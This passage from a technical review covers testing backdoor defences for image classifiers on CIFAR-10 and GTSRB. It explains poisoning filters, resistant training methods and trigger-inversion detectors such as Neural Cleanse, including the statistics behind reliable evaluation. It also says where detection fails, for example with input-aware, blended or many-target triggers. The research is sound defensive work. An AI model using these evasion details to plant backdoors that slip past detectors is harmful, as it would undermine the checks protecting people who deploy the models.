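A model detector classifies each network as a whole, so the tester has to count networks rather than images. The test needs clean networks as much as backdoored ones, because a detector that labels every network backdoored never misses an attack. Yang, Miller and Kesidis found that the published method BTI-DBF flagged every clean model as backdoored until they added a threshold. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger for each class, correctly classified clean CIFAR-10 models in 72% of trials.

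Studies also differ in what they count as a successful detection. Yang, Miller and Kesidis require the detector both to flag a backdoored model and to identify the correct target class. The same detector will have a higher detection rate in a study that only requires it to flag the model.

Detectors are often tested on ten backdoored networks, which gives only weak evidence of how well they work. If a detector catches all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate still extends down to about 69%. A detector with that rate would catch ten in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.69^10 ≈ 0.025), and a 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. Similarly, if a detector raises no false alarms on ten clean networks, its false positive rate could still be as high as 31%. Raising the lower bound on the detection rate to 90% takes 36 backdoored networks without a miss, and raising it to 95%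 takes 72.

The test suite has only three clean networks per dataset. These are enough to measure the normal accuracy of an unpoisoned network, but a detector that correctly classifies all three could still have a false positive rate as high as 71%. Tests of model detectors should use about 36 clean networks per dataset. The extra training is manageable because the same clean networks can be used for every attack and detector.

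Running a detector repeatedly on the same network does not enlarge the sample. Yang, Miller and Kesidis ran each detector five times on each of ten networks, with different random starting points, and calculated rates over 50 trials. If a detector succeeds in all 50, the lower bound on its detection rate is about 69%, not the 93% that 50 separate networks would give, because the repeats measure only how consistent the detector is on those ten networks. A count for each network would also show whether Neural Cleanse's 14 wrong verdicts on clean models came from three networks that it nearly always flags or from occasional errors across all ten.

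The clean networks should also cover the different ways their owners might have trained them, because a test with a single training recipe can miss false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a study of language models, sets its threshold at the highest score among clean models trained with one recipe. When the learning rate was four times lower, the detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms.

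### Thresholds, tuning and repeated runs

A tester has to fix every threshold before seeing the results on the test attacks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* instead reports its detector at the threshold with the highest DER. Finding that threshold requires already knowing which images carry the trigger, which is what the detector is meant to identify. Such scores are best treated as an upper limit on the detector's performance in practice.

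A defender can set a threshold from clean images alone, for instance at the score that 1% of the clean reserve set exceeds. With 2,500 reserved images, 25 exceed the threshold, but with 500 only five do, so the actual false positive rate could easily be double the intended one. If a method needs attacked examples for tuning, the tester should use attacks that do not appear in the final test.

Setting the upper limit in Spectral Signatures to the true number of poisoned images gives the method information no defender has. Abad and colleagues recommend running all defences with their default settings or putting equal effort into tuning each one. Otherwise, a new method may beat older ones only because its inventors tuned it more carefully.

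Test results vary by chance with the choice of images to poison, the training of the network, and any random steps in the defence. Repeating only the defence doesn't measure the variation from the first two. On CIFAR-10, the 9,000 stamped test images are enough to estimate one network's attack success rate (ASR) to within about half a percentage point, but they don't show how much the ASR would change for a network trained on a different draw. Abad and colleagues found that the ASR fluctuated strongly between runs for more than half of the defences they repeated.

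With only a few runs, printing every result is clearer than giving an average and a measure of spread. An average attack success rate (ASR) of 33% after a repair could mean that the attack still works about a third of the time on each of three networks, or that the repair worked perfectly on two and failed completely on the third. A defender with one network to repair would want to know which. The tester should also compare each repaired network with its own undefended version, so that differences between attacks are not mistaken for effects of the defence.

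### Running time and the cost when nobody has attacked

Abad and colleagues recommend reporting running time with and without each defence, on the same hardware. For a filter, the total should include the final retraining and the training of any extra network that supplies the scores. For a screen on incoming images, the useful figure is the delay per image. If a defence runs out of time or memory, the tester should list that as a failure, because averaging only the completed runs makes the method look more dependable than it is.

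The tester should time each defence on clean networks as well as backdoored ones, since Abad and colleagues found that some run more slowly when there is no backdoor to find. They should also measure accuracy in both cases, because a defender cannot know beforehand whether there is an attack. A filter with a 5% false positive rate removes 2,500 images from an untouched CIFAR-10 training set. Spectral Signatures removes images from every class even when none are poisoned, because the number it removes depends on the defender's guess at how many are poisoned.

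The damage can be much larger. When Abad and colleagues applied defences to networks trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, clean accuracy averaged about 68% after repair with NAD but only about 40% after repair with I-BAU. Even the good repair in the earlier example lowers clean accuracy from 93.65% to 90%. If it did the same to a clean network, it would add 365 errors per 10,000 ordinary images.

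## Testing defences that work on the training set

A defender who trains the network can use either a filter, which deletes suspect images, or a resistant training procedure, which leaves at least some poisoned images in the data and changes how the network learns from it.

### Filters that sort latent representations

Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn all assume that a network trained on the poisoned data has different latent representations for poisoned images and genuine images of the target class. The network classifies both a plane stamped with a patch and a real bird as "bird", but it responds to the patch in the first image and to feathers and wings in the second. These defences look for this difference in one of the last layers.

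For Activation Clustering, the defender trains a network on the whole suspect dataset and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image. For each label, such as "bird", the method reduces the activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the clusters stop changing. K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a rule for judging them. One rule flags a cluster that is much smaller than the other. Another measures how cleanly the two clusters separate. The rule that takes the most compute trains a new network without one cluster and uses it to classify the missing images. These are probably birds if the network labels most of them "bird", and probably planes stamped with the trigger if it labels most of them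 "airplane".

A poor rule deletes part of every clean class, which may be why Activation Clustering reduced clean accuracy so much in the test by Zhu, Wei and colleagues.

Spectral Signatures gives each image a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. For a class of n images, let hᵢ be the latent representation of image i. The method subtracts the class average from every representation and stacks the results into a matrix with one row per image. The top right singular vector of this matrix, v, is the direction along which the rows vary most. The score is the squared distance from the average along that direction:

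$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2, \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j$$

Suppose nine bird images have a value of 0 along v and one stamped plane image has a value of 10. The average is 1, so each bird image scores 1 and the plane image scores 81. Tran and colleagues delete the highest-scoring images in each class. The number they delete per class is 1.5 times the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned images.

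*Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes SPECTRE, a filter by Hayase and colleagues, as a more robust successor to Spectral Signatures. Clean images within a class, such as birds, differ in pose and background, and this natural variation can exceed the variation that the poison adds. SPECTRE reduces the representations to a few dominant directions, then estimates the average and spread of the clean images with statistics that a minority of outliers can't distort much. It uses these estimates to rescale the space so that clean images vary about equally in every direction. Any direction in which the images still vary more than expected is then more likely to come from the poison.

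SCAn treats each representation as a class average plus some variation, such as lighting or pose, and assumes that this variation follows the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates the distribution with the help of a clean reserve set. For each class, SCAn then measures how much better two averages fit the representations than one, and flags a class where the improvement is far larger than in a typical class. An all-to-all attack should weaken this test, because a typical class then contains poison too.

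### Too few poisoned images, or too many

A low poisoning rate makes the difference between poisoned and genuine images harder for these filters to detect. If poison makes up a share p of the target class, and d is the distance between the average poisoned and the average genuine representation, the poison adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. Spectral Signatures works only if this added variance is large compared with the natural variance of the genuine images. Let σ be the standard deviation of the genuine images in the direction where they vary most. On CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate, about 9% of the target class is poisoned, and the added variance reaches σ² when d is 3.5σ. At a 0.1% rate, only 1% of the class is poisoned, and d has to be about 10σ. If d is smaller, the direction of greatest variance, v, may reflect natural variation instead of poison,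 and the filter then removes unusual genuine images.

K-means has a similar problem, because splitting 5,000 bird images into two clusters can reduce the total spread more than putting 50 stamped planes in their own cluster. SPECTRE's rescaling should help at low poisoning rates because it shrinks the natural variation, and SCAn estimates that variation better by pooling the classes. Neither method can separate poisoned images from clean ones if the network hasn't learned to represent them differently, and some attacks are designed to remove that difference.

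The rare classes of GTSRB cause the opposite problem. At a 1% poisoning rate with the 20 km/h sign as the target, 392 poisoned images join about 200 genuine ones. If the genuine images are at 0 along v and the poisoned ones at 10, as before, the average is 6.6. A genuine image then scores about 44 and a poisoned one about 11, so Spectral Signatures deletes the genuine images first. Activation Clustering's size rule also flags the genuine images, because they form the smaller cluster. The retraining rule might flag both clusters, since a network trained without any genuine 20 km/h signs will probably classify them as some other speed limit. SPECTRE's robust statistics also assume that the outliers are a minority.

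A filter can wrongly flag images in a small, unpoisoned class. In GTSRB, two hundred clean images from one class show only about seven physical signs, so their representations may cluster by sign. A series of photos of one sign in deep shade could look like a poisoned group.

With a limit of 500 on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures deletes 750 images per class, or 15% of the dataset. The matching limit of 392 on GTSRB would delete 588 images per class, more than the rarest classes contain. It makes more sense to set the limit as a share of each class, or to identify the suspicious class first, as SPECTRE and SCAn try to do. A tester should also print how many genuine and how many poisoned images the filter deleted from each class, since a total over the whole dataset would not show the loss of an entire traffic sign.

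### Filters that train on one part of the data and test on another

Meta-Sift looks for clean images instead of poisoned ones. The defender needs only a modest number, which can then serve as the reserve set for another defence. A network trained on clean images does badly on poisoned ones, because it has not learned to label a stamped plane as a bird. Meta-Sift therefore gives each image a weight and searches for a split in which a network that fits the heavily weighted images makes large errors on the others. It then keeps the images it rates most likely to be clean.

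Choosing a mostly clean subset is easy at low poisoning rates. At a 1% rate, even a random draw of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images contains only about ten poisoned ones. But a useful reserve set has to cover every class, and in the 20 km/h example two out of three candidates are poisoned. The tester should therefore check the purity of the chosen subset class by class before running the defence that uses it.

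Incompatibility clustering, by Jin and colleagues, applies a related idea to the whole dataset. They call two groups of images incompatible if training on one does not improve accuracy on the other. They measure a subset's cohesion by training on a random part of it, typically a quarter or a half, and computing the error on the whole subset. They prove that if a dataset consists of two incompatible groups, the smallest subset with the lowest such error comes entirely from one group.

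Finding that subset exactly would require testing every possible subset, so the algorithm approximates it. It trains a model on a random part of the data, ranks all images by loss and keeps those with the lowest loss. It repeats this, keeping fewer images each time, until a small, consistent subset remains. It then removes that subset and starts again on the rest until it has divided up the whole dataset.

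To work out which subsets are clean, the algorithm trains one network on each subset and has it vote for every subset on which it classifies more than half of the images correctly. Each vote is weighted by the size of the subset used to train the network, and the algorithm keeps a subset if the total weight of its votes is more than half the size of the dataset. Clean images should win this vote as long as they are the majority of the whole dataset, even if most images in one rare GTSRB class are poisoned.

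Incompatibility clustering brought the attack success rate below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios across CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on GTSRB. In a comparison with three earlier defences, it succeeded in 22 of the 24 tests that used the standard dirty-label attack, while the best of the earlier defences succeeded in five. Jin and colleagues developed the method and ran this comparison themselves.

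### Training procedures that resist the backdoor

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) exploits the speed at which a network learns a trigger. Hundreds of poisoned images share the same patch and label, so their loss usually falls faster than the loss on ordinary images. ABL exaggerates the difference with a modified loss:

$$\ell' = \operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss on an image and γ is a threshold. When an image's loss drops below γ, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on ordinary images should stay near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned images drops well below it. A threshold of γ = 0.5 corresponds to 61% confidence in the label.

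Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, ran ABL, which needs no clean reserve set, with γ = 0.5 for every attack. They trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data), set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, and continued training on the other 99%. They then unlearned the 1% for five epochs by adjusting the weights to increase the loss on those images.

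ABL isolates a fixed 1% of the training images, so its test results depend on how many the attacker poisoned. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images. If the attacker poisoned 2,500, at least 2,000 stay in the training data, and the defence depends on the unlearning step to break the link between trigger and label. If the attacker poisoned only 50, at least 450 of the isolated images are clean, and ABL unlearns correct labels. With no poison, every isolated image is clean. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on unpoisoned data, ABL cut accuracy from 94.64% to 83.42% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.36% to 91.79% on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues add that the loss is sometimes a noisy indicator of which images are poisoned, and that ABL needs careful tuning.

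DBD, named for "decoupling the training process", first trains the network without labels, so the network can't link the trigger to the target label at this stage. In this self-supervised learning, the network learns to recognise altered copies of the same image. Zhao and Wressnegger used the default 1,000 epochs. DBD then trains only the final layer on the labels for ten epochs. Finally, it splits the dataset into halves, keeps only the labels of the more trustworthy half, and trains the whole network on both halves for another 200 epochs.

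DBD needs no clean images either, but it took about 12 times as long as normal training on CIFAR-10 and 39 times as long on GTSRB, or roughly 18 and 33 hours on one graphics card. On unpoisoned data it lost about two points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and five on GTSRB.

In proactive defensive backdoor (PDB), the defender plants a second backdoor. The defender chooses a secret trigger and a reversible rule for changing labels, such as moving each label one place along the list. During training, the defender adds trusted images that carry this trigger and the changed labels. At inference, the defender stamps every incoming image with the trigger and reverses the label change in the network's prediction. If labels move one place, the network should classify a stamped bird image as "cat", the next label, which the defender turns back into "bird". The defender's trigger is meant to override the attacker's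 when an image carries both.

This design makes the ASR misleading. Suppose the attacker's target is "airplane" and the attacker's trigger overrides the defender's on every image. The network outputs "airplane", the first label in the list, and reversing the shift turns it into "truck", the last. The ASR is then zero, although every triggered image that doesn't show a truck is misclassified. A tester has to measure PDB by robust accuracy, with both triggers on the image and the shift reversed.

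PDB needs more trusted data than competing defences. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it 10% of the training data as seed images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, PDB kept the ASR to 0.74% for a patch and 1.66% for Blended, but clean accuracy was only about 81%, against 94% without a defence. With the closely related PreAct-ResNet18, clean accuracy was 90–93% and the ASR stayed below 0.5%. A gap of about ten points between such similar networks suggests a problem with the settings more than with the method. On unpoisoned GTSRB, accuracy was 92.91% with PDB and 99.33% with normal training.

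### Keeping the images the network is unsure about

Like ABL, Zhao and Wressnegger's anti-backdoor coreset selection (ABCS) relies on the observation that networks learn poisoned images early, but ABCS uses it to choose clean images. It keeps a coreset, a smaller training set that still contains most of the useful information, by selecting the images that the network stays unsure about for longest. This discards many easy clean images along with the poisoned ones, so the defender doesn't have to tell the two apart.

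The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the network gives ten labels the probabilities p₁ to p₁₀, the entropy is −Σ p log p. It is about 0.08 if one label gets 99% and the others share the rest equally, 0.67 if two labels get 60% and 40%, and 2.30 if all ten are equally likely. Late in training the network is sure of nearly everything, so a single measurement separates clean from poisoned images poorly. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore average over many epochs:

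$$\text{CENT}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \operatorname{scale}_t\Big(-\sum_{c} p_t(c\mid x)\log p_t(c\mid x)\Big)$$

Here T is the number of epochs, p_t(c | x) is the probability that the network gives label c in epoch t, and scale_t stretches the values in each epoch to run from 0 to 1.

The procedure begins with ten warm-up epochs on the full dataset, which also determine the size of the coreset. In each of the next 40 epochs, which are for selection, the network trains once on all the data and then partly unlearns the images it is least sure of, using softer labels in place of the originals. On CIFAR-10, the labelled class gets 19% and each of the other nine gets 9%, which keeps the network unsure of hard clean images and widens the gap between them and the poisoned ones. The defender turns off random crops and mirroring during selection, because augmentation makes the network learn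 the trigger less steadily. Finally, the defender trains a network from scratch on the images with the highest scores.

Against a Blended attack, the coreset held 54% of CIFAR-10 and 33% of GTSRB. The CIFAR-10 coreset contained no poisoned images after either a patch or a Blended attack. Selection and final training together took slightly less time than normal training on both datasets.

Zhao and Wressnegger compared ABCS with five other training-time defences that need no clean data. They used ResNet-18, a 5% poisoning rate for the dirty-label attacks, class 0 as the target and five random runs per test. CBD first trains a backdoored network, then trains a second network to share as little information with the first as possible. V&B and Harvey use a backdoored network to separate suspect images from clean ones. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, averaged over the runs. Without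 a defence, clean accuracy was about 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on GTSRB, and the ASR was at least 95%.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, Blended | GTSRB, patch | GTSRB, Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 93.0% / 0.4% | 88.3% / 35.0% | 89.3% / 53.1% | 91.3% / 95.0% |
| DBD | 92.2% / 2.2% | 93.1% / 7.3% | 92.4% / 0.0% | 93.0% / 99.7% |
| CBD | 88.6% / 20.2% | 89.4% / 47.2% | 91.8% / 80.3% | 86.3% / 97.4% |
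| V&B | 94.6% / 0.9% | 94.1% / 0.9% | 93.4% / 0.1% | 92.9% / 98.0% |
| Harvey | 93.9% / 1.1% | 94.1% / 0.9% | 98.2% / 0.0% | 98.0% / 0.1% |
| ABCS | 94.4% / 1.0% | 94.6% / 0.8% | 98.3% / 0.0% | 98.1% / 0.4% |

ABL's 53.1% for a patch on GTSRB has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the defence almost certainly worked in some runs and failed completely in others. DBD stops the patch on GTSRB but not Blended. The blended picture covers the whole image, so self-supervised learning may group the poisoned images together before training uses any labels. The final layer can then attach the target label to the whole group.

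The choice of target also makes this a severe test on GTSRB. A 5% rate means 1,960 poisoned images, and the target, class 0 (the 20 km/h sign), has only about 200 genuine ones, so about nine in ten images in that class are poisoned. Overall accuracy would not show if the model stopped recognising such a rare sign, but Zhao and Wressnegger also plot accuracy by class and report that ABCS matched or beat normal training on the two signs that are hardest to classify.

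ABCS, the paper's own method, did best on average. Its mean attack success rate (ASR) over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 was 1.84%, against 15.32% for Harvey, which Zhao and Wressnegger had published a year earlier. Most of that lead came from two attacks, Low Frequency, which uses a smooth pattern without sharp edges, and Adaptive Blend, which aims to break latent separation. Over the other six, the mean was 1.0% for ABCS and 1.3% for Harvey. On GTSRB, Harvey was marginally better against Blended. The worst result matters more than the mean because an attacker can choose the trigger that works. On CIFAR-10, the worst ASR was 5.71% for ABCS and 75.42% for Harvey.

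ABCS also worked against an all-to-all Blended attack on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 1.86%. Low poisoning rates are likely to be harder for it, because the network learns a rare trigger more slowly and its predictions on poisoned images stay uncertain for longer. At a 1% rate, the coreset was slightly more likely to include poisoned images, though the ASR stayed below 5%. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test lower rates. An attack with 50 or fewer poisoned images would be an obvious next test, since other studies have planted working backdoors with as few as 20.

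### Giving the backdoor a branch of its own

Zhu, Wang and colleagues add a small branch to the network to learn the backdoor, then delete that branch after training. In their method, Trapping and Removing (TR), the branch runs alongside the main network, from the input straight to the final classifier. It has two or three convolutional blocks, depending on the main network. Early in training, the branch learns the trigger faster than the main network does, because a trigger is simple and the same in many images, while birds and trucks take more layers to recognise.

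Wang and colleagues tried a similar trap in 2022. They trained most of the network to reconstruct the input image as an extra task, so that it kept ordinary visual detail, and left a small classification head unprotected to absorb the backdoor. They then trained a new head on clean images. TR needs no clean images because the main network learns the ordinary task while the shortcut is still attached.

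TR has to keep the backdoor in the shortcut and everything else out of it, which is difficult. It combines the two branches' predictions and gives more weight to the less certain branch, so the main network can still learn an easy bird that the shortcut already recognises. This weighting alone would also let the main network learn stamped planes, so extra loss terms push the two branches towards different representations and different predictions, both within an epoch and relative to the previous epoch. On CIFAR-10, a version with the weighting but without these terms left the patch attack's ASR at 99.91%. With the terms and fixed equal weights, the ASR fell to zero, but clean accuracy was only 82%. The complete method reached about 90% clean accuracy with an ASR of zero, on a small network whose undefended accuracy was also about 90%.

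The comparison covers eleven defences, including TR, and ten attacks (six dirty-label and four clean-label). The table shows the CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18 at the default 10% poisoning rate. Fine-Pruning and NAD repair a trained model using 5% clean data. ASD, PIPD and ESTI separate suspect images from trusted ones during training, and ASD and ESTI start from small seed sets.

| Defence | ASR, patch | ASR, Blended | Mean ASR, ten attacks | Mean clean accuracy |
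|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 99.76% | 94.54% | 94.50% |
| Fine-Pruning | 1.92% | 10.61% | 20.63% | 91.66% |
| NAD | 1.83% | 1.38% | 10.31% | 88.64% |
| ABL | 0.70% | 7.04% | 28.22% | 83.65% |
| DBD | 3.06% | 3.78% | 21.15% | 88.02% |
| CBD | 2.13% | 15.27% | 34.73% | 84.67% |
| ASD | 1.09% | 3.62% | 20.52% | 91.33% |
| V&B | 0.62% | 0.53% | 4.32% | 92.92% |
| PIPD | 0.55% | 0.78% | 5.31% | 91.25% |
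| PDB | 0.74% | 1.66% | 1.50% | 81.70% |
| ESTI | 0.00% | 0.00% | 11.82% | 91.22% |
| TR | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.44% | 93.44% |

All eleven defences cut the patch attack's success rate (ASR) to about 3% or less, so on CIFAR-10 this attack no longer helps to rank them. TR, the paper's proposed method, has the best averages. V&B, an earlier method from the same group, comes closest on accuracy, and the two differ mainly on two clean-label attacks, Narcissus and PCBA. Without those, both have a mean ASR of about 0.5%. V&B does better against DUBA, an attack that hides its trigger in both the pixels and the frequencies of an image. With PreAct-ResNet18, ESTI has a slightly lower mean ASR than TR (0.47% against 0.54%), but its clean accuracy against the SIG attack fell to 44%.

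Without a defence, SIG succeeded on only 65% of triggered images with ResNet-18. This is below the 90% minimum suggested for the test suite, so stopping it would not count as a success for any defence. The tables also give a single figure for each pairing, with no spread over repeated runs, so small differences between the leading methods mean little.

On GTSRB, Zhu, Wang and colleagues again report the best averages for TR. They also ran seven attacks against TR and four rivals on a smaller network, WRN-16-1. TR had an ASR of 0.01% for a patch and zero for Blended, with clean accuracy of about 96%. NAD, the strongest rival on average, had ASRs of 0.37% and 7.46% on those two attacks. On CIFAR-10, TR took 1.3 times as long as normal training, compared with 3.2 times for PDB and 13 times for DBD.

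Testers have reason to doubt two of TR's settings, including the strength of the term that keeps the branches' predictions apart. On CIFAR-10 the strength is 1, and SIG starts to succeed above that value. On GTSRB, some attacks succeeded until the strength reached 2, so Zhu, Wang and colleagues start at 2 and lower it to 1 over the first 50 epochs. They could find these values because they knew the triggers and so could measure the ASR, which a defender can't do.

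The other setting is the number of blocks in the shortcut. Against the Input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 86% with one block, 1% with two and 65% with three. Zhu, Wang and colleagues derive the number from the main network's structure, so a defender would not have to guess. But because the defence failed with one block more or fewer, it has little margin for error against an unfamiliar trigger.

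The two 2026 studies report very different results for ABL. On GTSRB, the patch attack's ASR after ABL was 53% in one study and 6% in the other, and the Blended attack's was 95% and 40%. The studies used different networks, poisoning rates and target signs. Zhao and Wressnegger targeted the rare 20 km/h sign at a 5% rate, and poisoned images made up nine-tenths of that class. Zhu, Wang and colleagues targeted class 1, the 30 km/h sign, at a 10% rate. This added 3,921 poisoned images to about 2,200 genuine ones, so roughly two-thirds of the class was poisoned. Rerunning ABL with only the target sign changed would show how much of the gap comes from that choice.

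## Testing detectors that inspect a finished model

Most detectors that inspect a finished network use trigger inversion. For each class, they search for a small change to images from the other classes that makes the network assign them to that class. They flag the network if one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, because that class is probably the attacker's target.

### How Neural Cleanse works

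*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first widely used detector of this kind. Suppose an attacker has trained a network to label any image with a 3-by-3 patch as a bird. Changing nine pixels is then enough to make the network label any picture a bird. Making it label every picture a truck should take a much larger change, because there is no such shortcut for trucks.

Neural Cleanse represents a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask sets how much of the pattern replaces the original image:

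$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here i and j are the pixel's row and column, and c is the colour channel. A mask value of 1 overwrites the pixel, 0 leaves it alone, and 0.2 mixes in the pattern faintly, as in Blended. For each possible target class t, the method then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

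where X is a set of clean images, f is the network and ℓ is the ordinary classification loss. The first term falls as more images receive the label t. The second is the L1 size of the mask, which is simply the sum of its values, so a mask that overwrites a 3-by-3 patch has size 9. Without this term, the search could paint a whole bird over every image. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the mask shrinks while more than 99% of the clean images still reach class t.

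The search runs once per class, which means 10 times on CIFAR-10 and 43 times on GTSRB. The defender then checks whether one mask is unusually small. Suppose the ten searches on a CIFAR-10 network produce masks of size 12, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63, 65, 66 and 70. The median is 61.5, halfway between 61 and 62. The distances from the median, in order of size, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5, 8.5 and 49.5. Their own median is 3, and this is the median absolute deviation (MAD). Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives about 4.45, which would match the standard deviation if the sizes followed a normal distribution. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is therefore

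$$\frac{|12 - 61.5|}{1.4826 \times 3} \approx 11.1$$

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, so it flags this network and identifies the class with the mask of size 12 as the target. The mask of size 70 has an index of 1.9, but the method would not flag it at any index because a large mask does not suggest a backdoor. If the index used the mean and standard deviation instead of medians, the mask of size 12 would inflate the standard deviation and lie only about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

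The index measures how unusual a mask is, so a mask doesn't have to be tiny to have a high index. If the smallest mask in the example had a size of 52 instead of 12, its index would still be 2.1. A clean network can therefore set off a false alarm when nearly all its classes are equally hard to reach and one is slightly easier.

### What an index of 2 means

Wang, Yao and colleagues write that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. *BELT* (2023), which presents an attack on such detectors, restates this as a more than 95% probability that the model has a backdoor. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the detector tests every class and reports the most extreme one. If the mask sizes of a clean network were independent draws from a normal distribution, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations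 below the mean. The chance of at least one class doing so would be about 21% with ten classes and 63% with 43.

Measured false-alarm rates also rise with the number of classes. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Soldier* that Neural Cleanse flagged none of 65 clean CIFAR-10 networks and three of 15 clean GTSRB networks. Yang, Miller and Kesidis found false alarms in 28% of trials on CIFAR-10 and 38% on GTSRB. The amount of clean data may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Xu and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the entire clean training set, while Yang, Miller and Kesidis gave it ten images per class. Searching on so few images probably produces more erratic mask sizes. A customer is more likely to have ten images per class than a full training set.

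The threshold has little theory behind it. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) calls the choice somewhat arbitrary and instead computes the AUROC from each network's highest index. The AUROC doesn't measure whether the detector identifies the correct target class, and in that study Neural Cleanse failed to do so even in the few settings where the AUROC was above 0.7.

Settings differ between papers too. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which attacks pretrained image encoders, runs Neural Cleanse for 300 steps per class with a fixed λ of 0.02 and an extra penalty on ragged masks. Each run stops once the average confidence in the target class reaches 99%, possibly before the mask has shrunk as far as it can. An attack that evades this version might not evade one that keeps shrinking the mask. An attack paper should therefore also show that its version of Neural Cleanse detects a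 backdoor triggered by a plain patch.

### The original test on traffic signs

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on GTSRB but not CIFAR-10. They stamped a white 4-by-4 square in the bottom right corner of 10–20% of the training images, and the attack succeeded on 97.4% of triggered images. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index was above 3 for the backdoored network and below 2 for the clean one, and the method flagged only the attack's target class. With only one backdoored network and one clean one, the test gives almost no information about error rates.

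The team also checked whether the search had found the attacker's trigger or another weak spot. The recovered mask had a size of 14.7, close to the true 16, and lay in the same corner. The team then measured the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the backdoor. Their average activation was 43 on clean images, 304 with the real trigger and 270 with the recovered one, so the recovered trigger activated the same shortcut. A tester who knows the real trigger can repeat this comparison with little effort.

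### When the assumptions fail

Neural Cleanse assumes that the attacker uses one small pattern for all images and that few classes are targets. A Blended trigger that covers the whole image is not small. An exact copy at α = 0.2 needs a mask value of 0.2 at all 1,024 pixels. The mask's total size is then 205, far larger than any in the worked example. The search may still find a smaller pattern that sets off the same backdoor. On a face-recognition network, Wang, Yao and colleagues recovered a mask of size 311 for a trigger of size 3,481.

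If most classes are targets, the comparison between classes fails. Suppose six classes have masks of size 10 to 15 and the other four have masks of size 60 to 63. The median is then 14.5, and the smallest mask has an index of only 0.8. An all-to-all attack causes a different problem, because no small mask sends every image to the same class.

Other attacks can also make a backdoored network look more normal than a clean one. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a highest index of 1.32 for a clean CIFAR-10 network, and 0.81 and 1.65 for networks backdoored with two versions of its attack. Any threshold low enough to catch both backdoored networks would also flag the clean one.

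A clean class can also look suspicious because its ordinary features can act as a trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a CIFAR-10 trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse that resembles a real airplane, so a network naturally classifies images containing it as "airplane". The paper also shows a recovered trigger that works almost perfectly for an unpoisoned class, and notes that the search can get stuck before it finds even a simple patch.

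Neural Cleanse looks for one mask and one pattern that work on nearly every image, so it cannot return input-aware triggers, which differ from image to image. These triggers usually fail on images they weren't made for. When Nguyen and Tran stamped test images with triggers made for other images, the network still gave the correct label for 88.2% of them on CIFAR-10 and 96.8% on GTSRB. In their test of Neural Cleanse, the anomaly index stayed below 2 on both datasets.

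Later tests mostly agree that Neural Cleanse misses input-aware backdoors, but it does catch some. Xu and colleagues ran it on 15 CIFAR-10 networks with these backdoors and it flagged none. But the masks it recovered had an average size of 0.0, and an empty mask leaves every image unchanged, so the search itself may have failed. In Yang, Miller and Kesidis's tests, Neural Cleanse flagged such networks and named the right target in 44% of trials on CIFAR-10, but in only 10% on GTSRB. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that some of these networks also learn a single shortcut that works for many images.

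### Searching among the network's features

One response is to search for more kinds of change. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that earlier methods look only for fixed pixel patterns and so miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. Their method, FeatureRE, trains a small image-to-image network to alter each picture. The altered pictures must stay close to the originals and produce similar values in part of an inner layer of the classifier, but the changes to the pixels can differ from picture to picture.

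UNICORN extends Neural Cleanse's trigger search to triggers of unknown type. It learns to map the image into another representation, applies a mask and a pattern there, and maps the result back to pixels. If the learned mapping leaves the image unchanged, the search is the same as Neural Cleanse's. Other mappings can represent triggers that alter colours or inner features. Yang, Miller and Kesidis classify a network as backdoored if any class has a recovered trigger that works on more than 90% of images.

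This flexibility makes false alarms more likely, because a search that can change an image in many ways may also succeed on a clean network. In their tests, UNICORN flagged clean networks in about half of trials (48% on CIFAR-10 and 54% on GTSRB).

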